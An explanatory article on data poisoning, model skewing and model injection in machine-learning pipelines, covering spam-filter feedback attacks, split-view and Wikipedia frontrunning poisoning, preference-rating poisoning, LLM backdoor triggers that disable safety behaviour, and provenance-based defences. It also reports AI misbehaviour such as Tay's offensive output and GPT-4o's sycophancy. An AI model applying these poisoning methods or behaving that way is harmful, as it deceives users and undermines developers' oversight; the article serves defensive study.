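# Model skewing, data injection and model injection in machine-learning pipelines, and how provenance helps respond to them

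## What skewing and injection are, and the pipeline they enter

Developers build a machine-learning system by collecting examples and running a training algorithm that adjusts a model's numerical parameters (its weights) until its outputs fit those examples. The finished model then handles new inputs. Anyone who can change the examples, the weights or the surrounding code can therefore change what the system does, often without touching the application its users see. Model skewing, data injection and model injection are ways of doing this. Skewing pollutes the training data so that the model's judgements move in the attacker's favour. Data injection adds malicious examples to a training set, and model injection puts an altered model, or code that alters one, into the system. Provenance, the record of where a dataset or model came from, who changed it and how, helps defenders respond.

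*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known attack on training data to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. This taxonomy, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), supplies most of the field's standard terms, but practitioners also use others.

### The pipeline and who can write to it

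A machine-learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data to running a model and then training it again. Suppose a company runs a spam filter. It collects messages from its own users, buys a dataset from a supplier and perhaps scrapes some public web pages. Anyone who can send a message, edit one of those pages or work for the supplier can add to or alter the data at this stage. Developers of large language models are even more exposed because they scrape text from so many places. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys a domain on the list can change what later downloaders receive.

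The next step is labelling, in which a person or a program attaches the right answer (spam, not spam) to each example. Paid annotators may do this, or users may do it by pressing a button. The people who supply examples do not always control the labels. In malware detection, for instance, attackers can submit files to a shared analysis platform, but the labels come from anti-virus signatures or some other outside method. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that work without control of the labels clean-label poisoning.

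Data engineers clean the labelled examples and save a fixed copy, called a snapshot, for training. Fewer people can change the data at this stage, but the software they run can change it too. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), points out that data-processing libraries and training frameworks run inside the development environment, so a malicious one could reach the training data or the model's parameters.

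A training run uses the snapshot, the training code, a set of configuration choices and, very often, a pretrained model from another organisation. Each has its own authors. In federated learning, where many devices train locally and send weight updates to a central server, every participant can also influence the shared model directly.

The run's output goes into a model registry, where the company stores model versions and picks one to deploy. Anyone with the right credentials can replace a file there. Deployment loads the weights along with configuration files, the code that runs the model and, for a language model, the tokenizer, which splits text into units. OWASP notes that a change to any file the model needs to run can introduce malicious behaviour, so protecting only the weights is not enough.

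Finally, the filter's users click "not spam" on some messages, and the company retrains on those clicks. This again lets outsiders alter the training data, and this time they can watch how the model behaves before deciding what to submit. In the real-world incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, including campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, the attackers made their poisoned samples after the model's release and relied on its continuing updates. This retraining also places part of the training data in the live system, outside the development environment. OWASP recommends separate storage areas for external data, data engineering, training and operation, each with its own access rules, so that a breach in a weakly guarded area does not automatically reach the training set.

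### What the terms cover

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, divides it into data injection, which adds corrupt examples, and data manipulation, which changes existing ones, for example by altering their labels. A defender can look for where and when an injected example arrived, but a manipulated example still carries the name of its original, innocent source, so the evidence lies in the edit. AWS therefore advises recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when.

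The meaning of "model skewing" is less settled. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018), drawing on experience defending Gmail, uses the term specifically for polluting a classifier's training data to shift the boundary between inputs it treats as good and bad in the attacker's favour. He distinguishes this from feedback weaponization, in which attackers use reports and ratings to get legitimate content penalised.

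OWASP's draft *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023) defines skewing (ML08) as manipulating the distribution of the training data so that the model behaves undesirably. Taken literally, this covers nearly all data poisoning, which has its own entry (ML02) with an almost identical definition. In ML08's narrower example, a loan applicant feeds a lender's system fake records in which high-risk applicants received loans, the lender retrains the model on them, and the applicant's chance of approval rises. Most of the defences in the entry also concern feedback. The two sources are therefore closer in their examples than in their definitions, and both fit a description of skewing as polluting training data, usually through user feedback, so that the decision boundary moves in the attacker's favour. The NIST taxonomy's index has no entry for skewing, which would fall under data poisoning there.

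The same attack can involve both skewing and data injection. Suppose a spam filter blocks a message when more than half of the similar messages in its training set are labelled spam. It holds 1,000 similar messages, 900 of them labelled spam, so it blocks the message. An attacker's accounts then exchange another 900 such messages and mark them all "not spam". The spam share falls from 90% to about 47% (900 of 1,900), and after retraining the filter lets the messages through. The effect is skewing, and the method is data injection because the attacker added records without altering existing ones. Flipping the labels on 500 of the original 900 spam messages would have had much the same effect, but the method would have been data manipulation.

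"Model injection" has no agreed meaning either. The nearest term is model poisoning, which in the NIST taxonomy covers attacks where the adversary controls the model and its parameters, either by sending malicious updates in federated learning or by supplying a model that contains malicious code. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) say that even "poisoning" is underspecified, and they distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning by who does the training. In data poisoning, the attacker supplies data and the victim trains on it using the victim's own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure, and perhaps the data, and hands over a finished model. The model poisoning entry in OWASP's Top 10 (ML10) concerns manipulated parameters, but its example, a bank's cheque reader that mistakes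 a 5 for a 2, also allows for altered training images, which others would call data poisoning. The threat described in RAND's *Model Manipulation* is the closest to model injection: an attacker alters or replaces a pretrained model and hides malicious functions in its weights, architecture, configuration or execution environment. RAND also includes model theft, which is a different problem.

A defender can narrow down the source of bad behaviour by retraining the model with trusted code, on the same data snapshot and from a trusted starting model. If the bad behaviour returns, the fault is probably in the data. Otherwise, the more likely source is the model files, the original code or the model that training started from. The defender must compare the models' behaviour rather than their weights, because training involves randomness and two runs that nobody has tampered with can produce different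 weights.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want the system to fail in general. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters in which the attacker planted "spam" training emails full of words common in legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began blocking real messages. In NIST terminology, this is an availability attack because it aims to make the system useless. This kind of attack is also the easiest to notice because the usual measures of accuracy drop.

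A targeted attack changes the model's output on only a small number of chosen inputs. A test set usually contains few or none of them, so the overall score barely changes. Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks notoriously hard to defend against, and they cite an impossibility result for one variety, subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker targets every input that shares certain features. Skewing resembles a targeted attack in that the spammer in the toy case wants one kind of error, but the spammer wants it on a whole class of messages.

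A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. Gu and colleagues presented the first attack of this kind, BadNets, in 2017. In BadNets, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and relabels them as a class of the attacker's choosing, so the classifier learns to assign any image with the patch to that class. With language models, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and the hidden behaviour can be the loss of the model's safety restrictions. The attacker needs access first to the training data or the model, and later to the inputs, where the trigger has to appear. A backdoored model should perform about as well as a clean one on ordinary inputs (Fendley and colleagues list this among the measures of a successful attack), so a good test score is weak evidence that no backdoor exists.

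### Drift, crafted inputs and prompt injection

Training data can also change without an attack, for example when customers take up new slang, a company enters a new market or a sensor ages. This is called data drift, and it can also make a model worse. Joint guidance from the NSA, the FBI and other agencies treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift as three separate areas of risk.

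Drift and attacks can be hard to tell apart. AWS recommends monitoring for shifts in the data because a shift can be an early sign of tampering, but ordinary drift can trigger the same alert. The normal remedy for drift is to retrain on fresh data, and an attacker may be waiting to exploit that. Vassilev and colleagues describe this risk in detectors that watch industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its signals. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during that period, and the retrained detector then misses the real attack.

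Drift and attack differ in their cause, which a graph of averages does not show. Source records help more because defenders can use them to split the new data into segments, groups of examples that share a source attribute such as an account, a device or a supplier. Drift is more likely if the shift appears across many unrelated segments, and an attack is more likely if it comes almost entirely from forty accounts opened last week. Neither pattern is proof, since a patient attacker can spread the work over many accounts and one large new customer's data can look very unusual.

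In an evasion attack, the attacker crafts an input that a finished model gets wrong, without changing the model as poisoning does. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several repeated attachments, and put an invisible one full of reputable domain names before it. Restoring last month's model can undo a poisoning attack that began this month, but it probably wouldn't stop an evasion attack like this one, because the older model is likely to have the same weakness.

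Prompt injection also does not change the model's weights. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can place instructions in text that the model reads while in use. In indirect prompt injection, that text is in a web page or document that the system fetches. Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from data poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation, where the system looks up documents in a store and adds them to the model's input. OWASP argues that such a store serves the same purpose as training data, controlling what the model does, and so needs the same protection. By that reasoning, a company should know who added each document, as it should for each training example.

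### Provenance and the lineage graph

An artifact is any stored item in the pipeline, such as a dataset snapshot, a software package or a file of weights. To keep a record of artifacts, people need to identify each one exactly. A file name isn't enough, because somebody can change a file and keep its name. They can instead use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of web-scale datasets release hashes, so that downloaders can check that they received the data the publisher collected. If the data was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash, the hash will still match.

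A matching hash also doesn't help if the attacker can replace the published hash along with the file. A digital signature addresses this because the publisher computes it with a secret key, and anyone with the corresponding public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. An attestation is a signed statement of who or what produced an artifact, from which inputs and by which process. Organisations can record signatures and attestations in a transparency log, a public list that only accepts additions and makes later tampering detectable.

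Put together, these records form a lineage graph, with arrows running from each input to whatever somebody made from it. For the spam filter, a small piece of it might look like this:

```
user reports ──┐
               ├──> snapshot 7 ──┬──> run 12 ──> model 12
supplier data ─┘                 │
                                 └──> run 13 ──> model 13


^
pretrained model B ─────────────────────┘
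```

The hashes identify the items, and the attestations are the evidence for the arrows. An attestation for run 12 would list the hash of snapshot 7, the version of the training code and the hash of model 12.

Following the arrows backwards from any item in the pipeline shows what went into it. Suppose model 13 starts letting through messages that contain a certain odd phrase. An investigator can trace the model back to run 13, then to snapshot 7 and pretrained model B, and then to the user reports and the supplier's data. If model 12 handles the same messages correctly, pretrained model B is the most likely cause, because the two models have all their data in common. However, the runs may also have used different code or settings, which is a good reason to record those too.

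Following them forwards shows what a given input reached. If the supplier announces that intruders had access to its dataset in March, the company can trace the supplier's data to snapshot 7, both runs and both models. If the warning concerns pretrained model B instead, only model 13 is affected and model 12 can stay in service. The forward trace also lists the models that may need retraining or unlearning (removing the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch).

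Tracing the provenance graph in either direction does not establish that a given source did harm. A model can descend from a poisoned dataset and still behave well, and a snapshot may contain millions of examples of which only a few hundred matter. The graph narrows the search to certain sources and runs, but finding the responsible examples requires analyzing the model and its data.

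## How attackers skew a model through user feedback

User reports are the easiest part of the lineage graph for an outsider to write to. A spammer can change a spam filter without access to the company's servers, using only some accounts and the "not spam" button.

### From a click to a moved boundary

When a user clicks "not spam", the mail service stores which account clicked, on which message and when. A program later collects these events and labels each reported message "legitimate". The user's verdict normally overrides the filter's, since the button exists to catch the filter's mistakes. Once the labelled messages are in a snapshot, a falsely reported message looks like any other training example unless the snapshot also records who reported it.

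What the label does next depends on the training algorithm. SpamBayes, an open-source filter popular in the 2000s, is simple enough to follow by hand. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out its scoring rule, which amounts to this for each word:

```
word score = s / (s + h)

s = share of spam training messages that contain the word
h = share of legitimate training messages that contain the word
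```

Suppose the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the name of a fake pill appears in 400 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. Then s is 8%, h is 0.2%, and the name's score is about 0.98. Now the spammer uses several accounts to report another 400 messages containing the name as "not spam". The legitimate class grows to 5,400 messages, 410 of which contain the name, so h rises to about 7.6% and the score falls to 0.51.

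SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words into a score for the whole message. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate at 0.15 or below, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. It ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, which now include the pill's name, so messages that used to score above 0.9 can now score below it. The decision boundary has therefore moved without any change to the thresholds or the code.

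Attackers get more than one chance to do this because drift forces the company to keep retraining its filter. Nelson and colleagues, for example, assume weekly retraining. Each round includes whatever the accounts have filed since the last one.

Some companies now retrain much more often than weekly. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, described a process that turns users' interactions with its model into training signals and can produce a new version every five hours. Honest and dishonest corrections both reach the model faster this way, and staff have less time to look at each batch.

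### Campaigns against webmail filters

Spammers have used this route for many years. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others over spam sent to Hotmail, its webmail service. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (2010), Scarrow, Microsoft's general manager of safety services, wrote that the defendants had allegedly opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reported that an associate of Mizhen had defended the messages by pointing to the many users who moved them from the junk folder to the inbox. If the allegation was right, the fake clicks served both as training labels and as evidence that people wanted the mail.

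Spammers can also vote from stolen accounts. *Spam or ham* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider and described bots that voted "not spam" from compromised accounts. These votes delayed filtering, so the spammers' mail servers could keep sending for longer. The study's clustering method found 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. A rule against new accounts would do little to stop this attack, since a stolen account may have years of honest use. Blocking the account also discards the real owner's reports.

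By 2018 Bursztein was describing such campaigns against Gmail as a regular occurrence. Some of the most advanced spammer groups were reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam", and he counted at least four large attempts to skew the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say that any succeeded. Gmail combined several classifiers with a sender reputation system, which probably limited the effect of false reports alone.

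### When correct labels carry the attack

An attacker can also mislead a filter without filing false reports. In a 2008 experiment on SpamBayes, Nelson and colleagues filled spam with words from ordinary mail. They assumed that the attacker could only send messages and that the victim would always train on them with the correct label, spam.

Researchers drew training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails and added attack messages. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine and measured errors on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. In the most effective practical version of the attack, each attack message contained 90,000 common words from Usenet discussion groups. With 101 such messages, 1% of the training set, the SpamBayes filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

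That 1% is the attack's share of messages; its share of the text was far larger. At 204 messages, the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset, so a simple check on message length would have flagged it. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that attackers could adapt to such checks.

A narrower version of the attack needed much less text. The researchers picked one legitimate message as a target (their example is a competitor's bid for a contract) and sent spam containing words likely to appear in it. With 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000, correctly guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the 20 targets. They also warned that attack messages labeled "legitimate" could be even more powerful because they could put spam into the inbox, which was the aim of the Hotmail and Gmail campaigns.

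MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, includes a similar case in malware detection. Somebody took a sample from a common ransomware family, used a tool to rewrite its code into many "mutant" variants, and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service to which anyone can upload suspicious files. Several security vendors then began to classify the variants as that ransomware, even though most of the variants would not run. This was clean-label poisoning, because the uploader did not control the labels.

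AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, explains how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed the poisoning. Reports of one ransomware family had jumped, and many of the samples had arrived within a short time. Their code was 74 to 98% similar, and every file had the same compile time. An analyst looking at one file at a time would have missed the pattern. The recorded effect was that vendors mislabelled broken files, which is much less serious than missing working ransomware.

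### Ratings and language models

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, used its conversations with users as training data. According to MITRE ATLAS, a coordinated group fed it racist and offensive language, partly through a command that made Tay repeat whatever they wrote, and Tay began using such language unprompted with other users.

Developers now often collect ratings as well. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, and the developer adjusts the model to make well-rated answers more likely, a step called preference tuning. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that users can exploit this step, even though it seems safer than Tay's arrangement because they can rate answers but not write them. In the paper's attack, an ordinary user prompts the model so that it is about equally likely to give a true or a false statement, and upvotes the false one whenever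 it appears.

In the main experiments, the researchers tuned Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. One of the attacker's false claims was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The model chose that claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attacker's prompts had also included the question. For false financial headlines, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed.

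The number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the total. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings don't cancel the attacker's because they mostly concern other things, while the attacker's all push the model in the same direction. If this holds for larger models, a company cannot rely on honest users' ratings to offset an attacker's.

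Open-ended answers were much harder to change. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model went back to its original answer, even after 5,000 ratings, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, as the standard 200 poisoned ratings led the model to write code that skipped a security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to replace what it knows.

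The results above come from KTO, a training method that learns from single up or down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the reported effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO, but it looks much weaker. Their evidence is strongest for biasing a small model's choice between options it already has, and they could not test the safeguards that commercial developers may use.

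A later paper, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), considers an attacker who can only flip which of two stored answers is marked as preferred. In AWS's terms, flipping these preferences is data manipulation. The paper analyses DPO mathematically for a simplified class of models, and notes that a flipped preference affects the finished model less directly and less predictably than a falsified numerical reward would.

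Bad ratings can harm a chatbot even without an attacker. Many developers first train a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. *CleanRM* (2026) describes reward models that memorise individual errors in the ratings and pass the resulting bias on to the chatbot. In its examples, chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model, or with four existing methods for correcting noisy ratings, gave harmful answers to prompts that asked them to play an amoral persona. The paper's remedy uses a small number of ratings known to be clean. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens.

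### Limiting what each account can contribute

Suppose a company's spam filter receives 200,000 "not spam" reports in weeks 12 to 15 of the year. Forty accounts file 30,000 of them (15%), an average of 750 each, all for one spammer's messages.

Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. If the company counts at most 20 reports per account over the four weeks, only 800 reports from the attacker's forty accounts count. If no honest user exceeds the cap, the other 170,000 reports all still count, and the attacker's share falls to 800 of 170,800, about 0.5%.

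The spammer can respond by spreading the same 30,000 reports over more accounts:

| Attacker's accounts | Reports filed by each | Reports left after a cap of 20 | Share of all remaining reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 750 | 800 | 0.5% |
| 400 | 75 | 8,000 | 4.5% |
| 1,500 | 20 | 30,000 | 15% |

The cap removes nothing when the attacker uses 1,500 accounts. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person pretends to be many. Bursztein notes that limits of this kind, which are common across the industry, have encouraged a black market in accounts and IP addresses. The Hotmail defendants allegedly had millions of accounts. At that scale even a cap of one report per account would not help, because a million single reports would far outnumber the 170,000 honest ones. A cap does raise the attacker's costs, by an amount that depends on how hard it is to get an account.

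The 0.5% figure can also be misleading. A filter classifies the spammer's messages based mostly on similar messages, and if honest users rarely report that kind of mail, 800 false reports could still make up most of the filter's training data on it. Language models may be more vulnerable, since 100 poisoned ratings were enough in one of the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. With a cap of 20 ratings per account, an attacker would need five accounts to submit that many.

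A cap also excludes honest data, often the best the company has. Moore and Clayton, in *Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, studied PhishTank, a site where volunteers report suspected phishing pages and vote on each other's reports. In data from 2007, 3,798 people took part, but 25 moderators cast 74% of the votes. The busiest contributors were also the most accurate. Other users voted down 44% of the submissions from people who had submitted only once, against 1.2% for the top submitters. A low cap would have excluded much of the work of the most active contributors. Moore and Clayton judged a cap unworkable for PhishTank and easy to defeat with extra identities.

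Bursztein also suggests decaying weights, a softer alternative in which each further report from the same account counts for less. If the first report counts fully, the second a half, the third a third and so on, 750 reports from one account add up to about 7.2, and the forty accounts together to about 288. If the spammer splits the work over 1,500 accounts with 20 reports each, the total weight is about 5,400, whereas the cap would have let through the full 30,000. Each further report from a heavy honest reporter still counts for something, but the company discounts it too, and an attacker with 30,000 accounts filing one report each avoids the discount entirely.

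The company could instead give more weight to people who have been right before. PhishTank's developers told Moore and Clayton that they did this. But an attacker can easily earn a good record. About 97% of PhishTank submissions really were phishing, so a bot that voted "phish" every time would soon have looked reliable. Excluding everyone with an error rate above 5% would have removed 44% of submitters, along with 8,433 valid reports. Moore and Clayton suggest that the site might do best relying only on its trusted moderators when it suspects an attack. A company could keep a similar group of vetted reporters in reserve. It can also use source records to test each account's reports as a group.

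### Comparing models and keeping a fixed test

Before it deploys a retrained filter, the company can run it next to the current one on the same incoming mail without affecting users. Bursztein calls this a dark launch. Staff can then look at the messages on which the two filters disagree. If most of these are messages that the current filter blocks and the new one would deliver, and they come from a handful of senders, someone should look at the reports behind the change before release. The company can also test the new filter on a small fraction of real users (an A/B test) or on stored past traffic.

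Running two models takes more computing time, and people have to review the cases where they disagree. Some of the differences will be improvements, since the company retrains the filter to change its verdicts. An attacker can also move the boundary a little in each round, so that no weekly comparison looks alarming. Comparing against a model from several months ago would make a slow shift easier to see, though ordinary drift will also have had longer to build up.

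Nelson and colleagues tried the same idea on single messages. Their defence trains a small filter with and without each candidate message and rejects the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. In a preliminary test, it caught every message from the word-list attacks and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not identify the attack messages aimed at one future email, because the harm appears only when that email arrives. The defence also has to train filters repeatedly for every candidate message, which would take a lot of computation with large models.

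The last of Bursztein's three defences is a test set that he calls a golden dataset. Staff choose a representative collection of known attacks and normal content, and deploy a new model only if it classifies them accurately. They have to keep user reports out of this set, or the attacker can corrupt it along with the training data. They also have to keep adding to it, since a model that catches last year's spam may miss this year's.

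If 10 of 2,000 test messages resemble the spammer's, a filter that fails on all 10 loses only half a percentage point on its overall score. Separate pass marks for each kind of message would catch the failure, but only for kinds that someone thought to include. The general-knowledge test in *LLM Hypnosis* had the same weakness and gave little sign that the model had come to favour false headlines.

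OpenAI had both defences in place in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but they did not prevent the release of a sycophantic model. No attacker was involved. The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

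OpenAI's fixed evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users who tried the new model in the A/B test seemed to like it, but user approval is a poor check on a model that user approval has skewed. Some expert testers came closest to the problem when they said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company completed the rollout on April 25 and began returning users to the previous version three days later.

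### Feedback weaponization

Attackers can also use reports against legitimate content, some for revenge and others to cover their tracks. Bursztein describes 4chan users who left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the Apple and Google stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to eliminate a competitor.

In the spam filter, weaponization would mean reporting a rival's newsletters as spam. The reports become labels as before, but the filter now learns to block mail that people want. If the company automatically blocks senders after enough complaints, the attacker can succeed sooner, without any retraining. Comparing models or running a fixed test won't reveal this attack because the model has not changed.

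Bursztein therefore advises against letting user feedback trigger punishment directly. The company should first judge whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence, such as the sender's history. Real spam keeps arriving while staff make these checks. Discounting "spam" reports protects legitimate senders but lets more junk through, and users lose some real mail when the company discounts "not spam" reports to keep spammers out.

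Agreement among reporters is weak evidence of collusion. PhishTank users whose votes were mostly disputed had voted on the same pages nearly ninety times as often as chance would predict. Moore and Clayton thought the most likely explanation was that well-meaning people were making the same mistakes. Volunteers once voted that eBay's own website was a phishing page.

The company also needs to be careful about whom it blames. Bursztein's team saw many cases in which attackers inflated the ratings of legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get its owner punished. If forty accounts suddenly mark a shop's newsletters "not spam", the shop may have paid for the clicks, or a competitor may have arranged them to get the shop blocked. The company can tell from the reports which accounts filed them, but not who was behind those accounts.

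## How poisoned data is injected before training

An attacker who gets documents into the training set before the first run can choose every word of them, whereas people who give feedback can only react to what a model has already done. The attacker also doesn't need an account with the company that trains the model.

### Where outside data comes in

Large language models get most of their text from the web during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run their own crawlers or download text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone who publishes a web page may therefore add text to the training data, but the page must first pass the developer's filters.

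A company that buys or downloads a ready-made dataset also relies on all of that dataset's sources. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that people rarely downloaded the largest public image collections whole and mostly used smaller datasets drawn from them. A poisoned image in a large collection could reach users of a smaller dataset who had never checked where its images came from.

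After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of example requests and answers. Outside contractors write many of these. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors, though researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web. A dishonest contractor would have an advantage over someone who only owns a web page, because the contractor may write both the request and the answer that the model learns to give. Other examples come from existing models, and training on them may pass those models' faults to the new one.

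### When the content behind an address changes

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the images from those addresses. When a listed domain expires, somebody else can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who later downloads from it see different images. The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the images, but cannot change the captions, because they are stored in the list.

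At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which has about 408 million images, that is roughly 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and some of the domains hosting its images expired during that time. Even on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

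To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning only an error message. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, because they included only visitors who requested nearly all of the addresses they controlled for a dataset.

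They also tested whether so few images could do any harm. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A second version, meant to get a chosen image classed as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used split-view poisoning in a real attack. They looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, the only match was a domain squatter serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed in some way, across 4.2 million domains. The team inspected a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. They did not inspect most of the changed domains or check the other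 eight of the paper's ten datasets.

### Edits timed before a snapshot

Nobody can buy a Wikipedia page, but an attacker can edit one shortly before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. Developers train on full copies of the site that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. The copying follows a predictable schedule, so the attacker can time the edit. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but an edit that was on the page at the moment of copying stays in the copy.

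The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles into a snapshot. Across the other language editions they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They calculated these rates from earlier snapshots and 18 months of edit history, without making any edits. The rates don't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive IP addresses, so the researchers consider rates this high unlikely in practice, but an attacker would need far less. According to Souly and colleagues, 6.5% of Wikipedia's text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for pretraining language models.

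### What hashes and delays can fix

A published list of hashes stops split-view poisoning if the maintainer computed them before the attack and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets began publishing hashes of their images. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

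Checking images against their original hashes can discard a lot of usable data. Carlini and colleagues had an original 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A downloader that rejected every mismatch would have discarded the other 1.8 million, even though a website can change a file's hash just by resizing or recompressing the image. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes like these, so they would keep more images, but a capable attacker could alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matched.

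Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the official snapshot already contains the malicious edit when anyone computes its hash. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could instead hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. On English Wikipedia, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also protect most of them, unless the attacker used many accounts to keep restoring the edits.

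Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to correct it. An ordinary web page can also change completely for innocent reasons. For such data, the researchers suggest trusting a claim or caption only if it appears on many different websites, but an attacker who controls enough websites could defeat this check.

### How many documents an attack needs

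Earlier researchers studying pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed that share, large models would be hard to poison. A model trained on 260 billion tokens (the pieces into which software splits text) would require 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. They tested whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the training set.

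The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the larger models also received much more clean data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was for the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

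The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They regarded a rise of 50 after the trigger as a clear success, and it rose by over 200 in the poisoned models.

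Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the team made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German at a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Hillel and colleagues found something similar with poisoned ratings. One possible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

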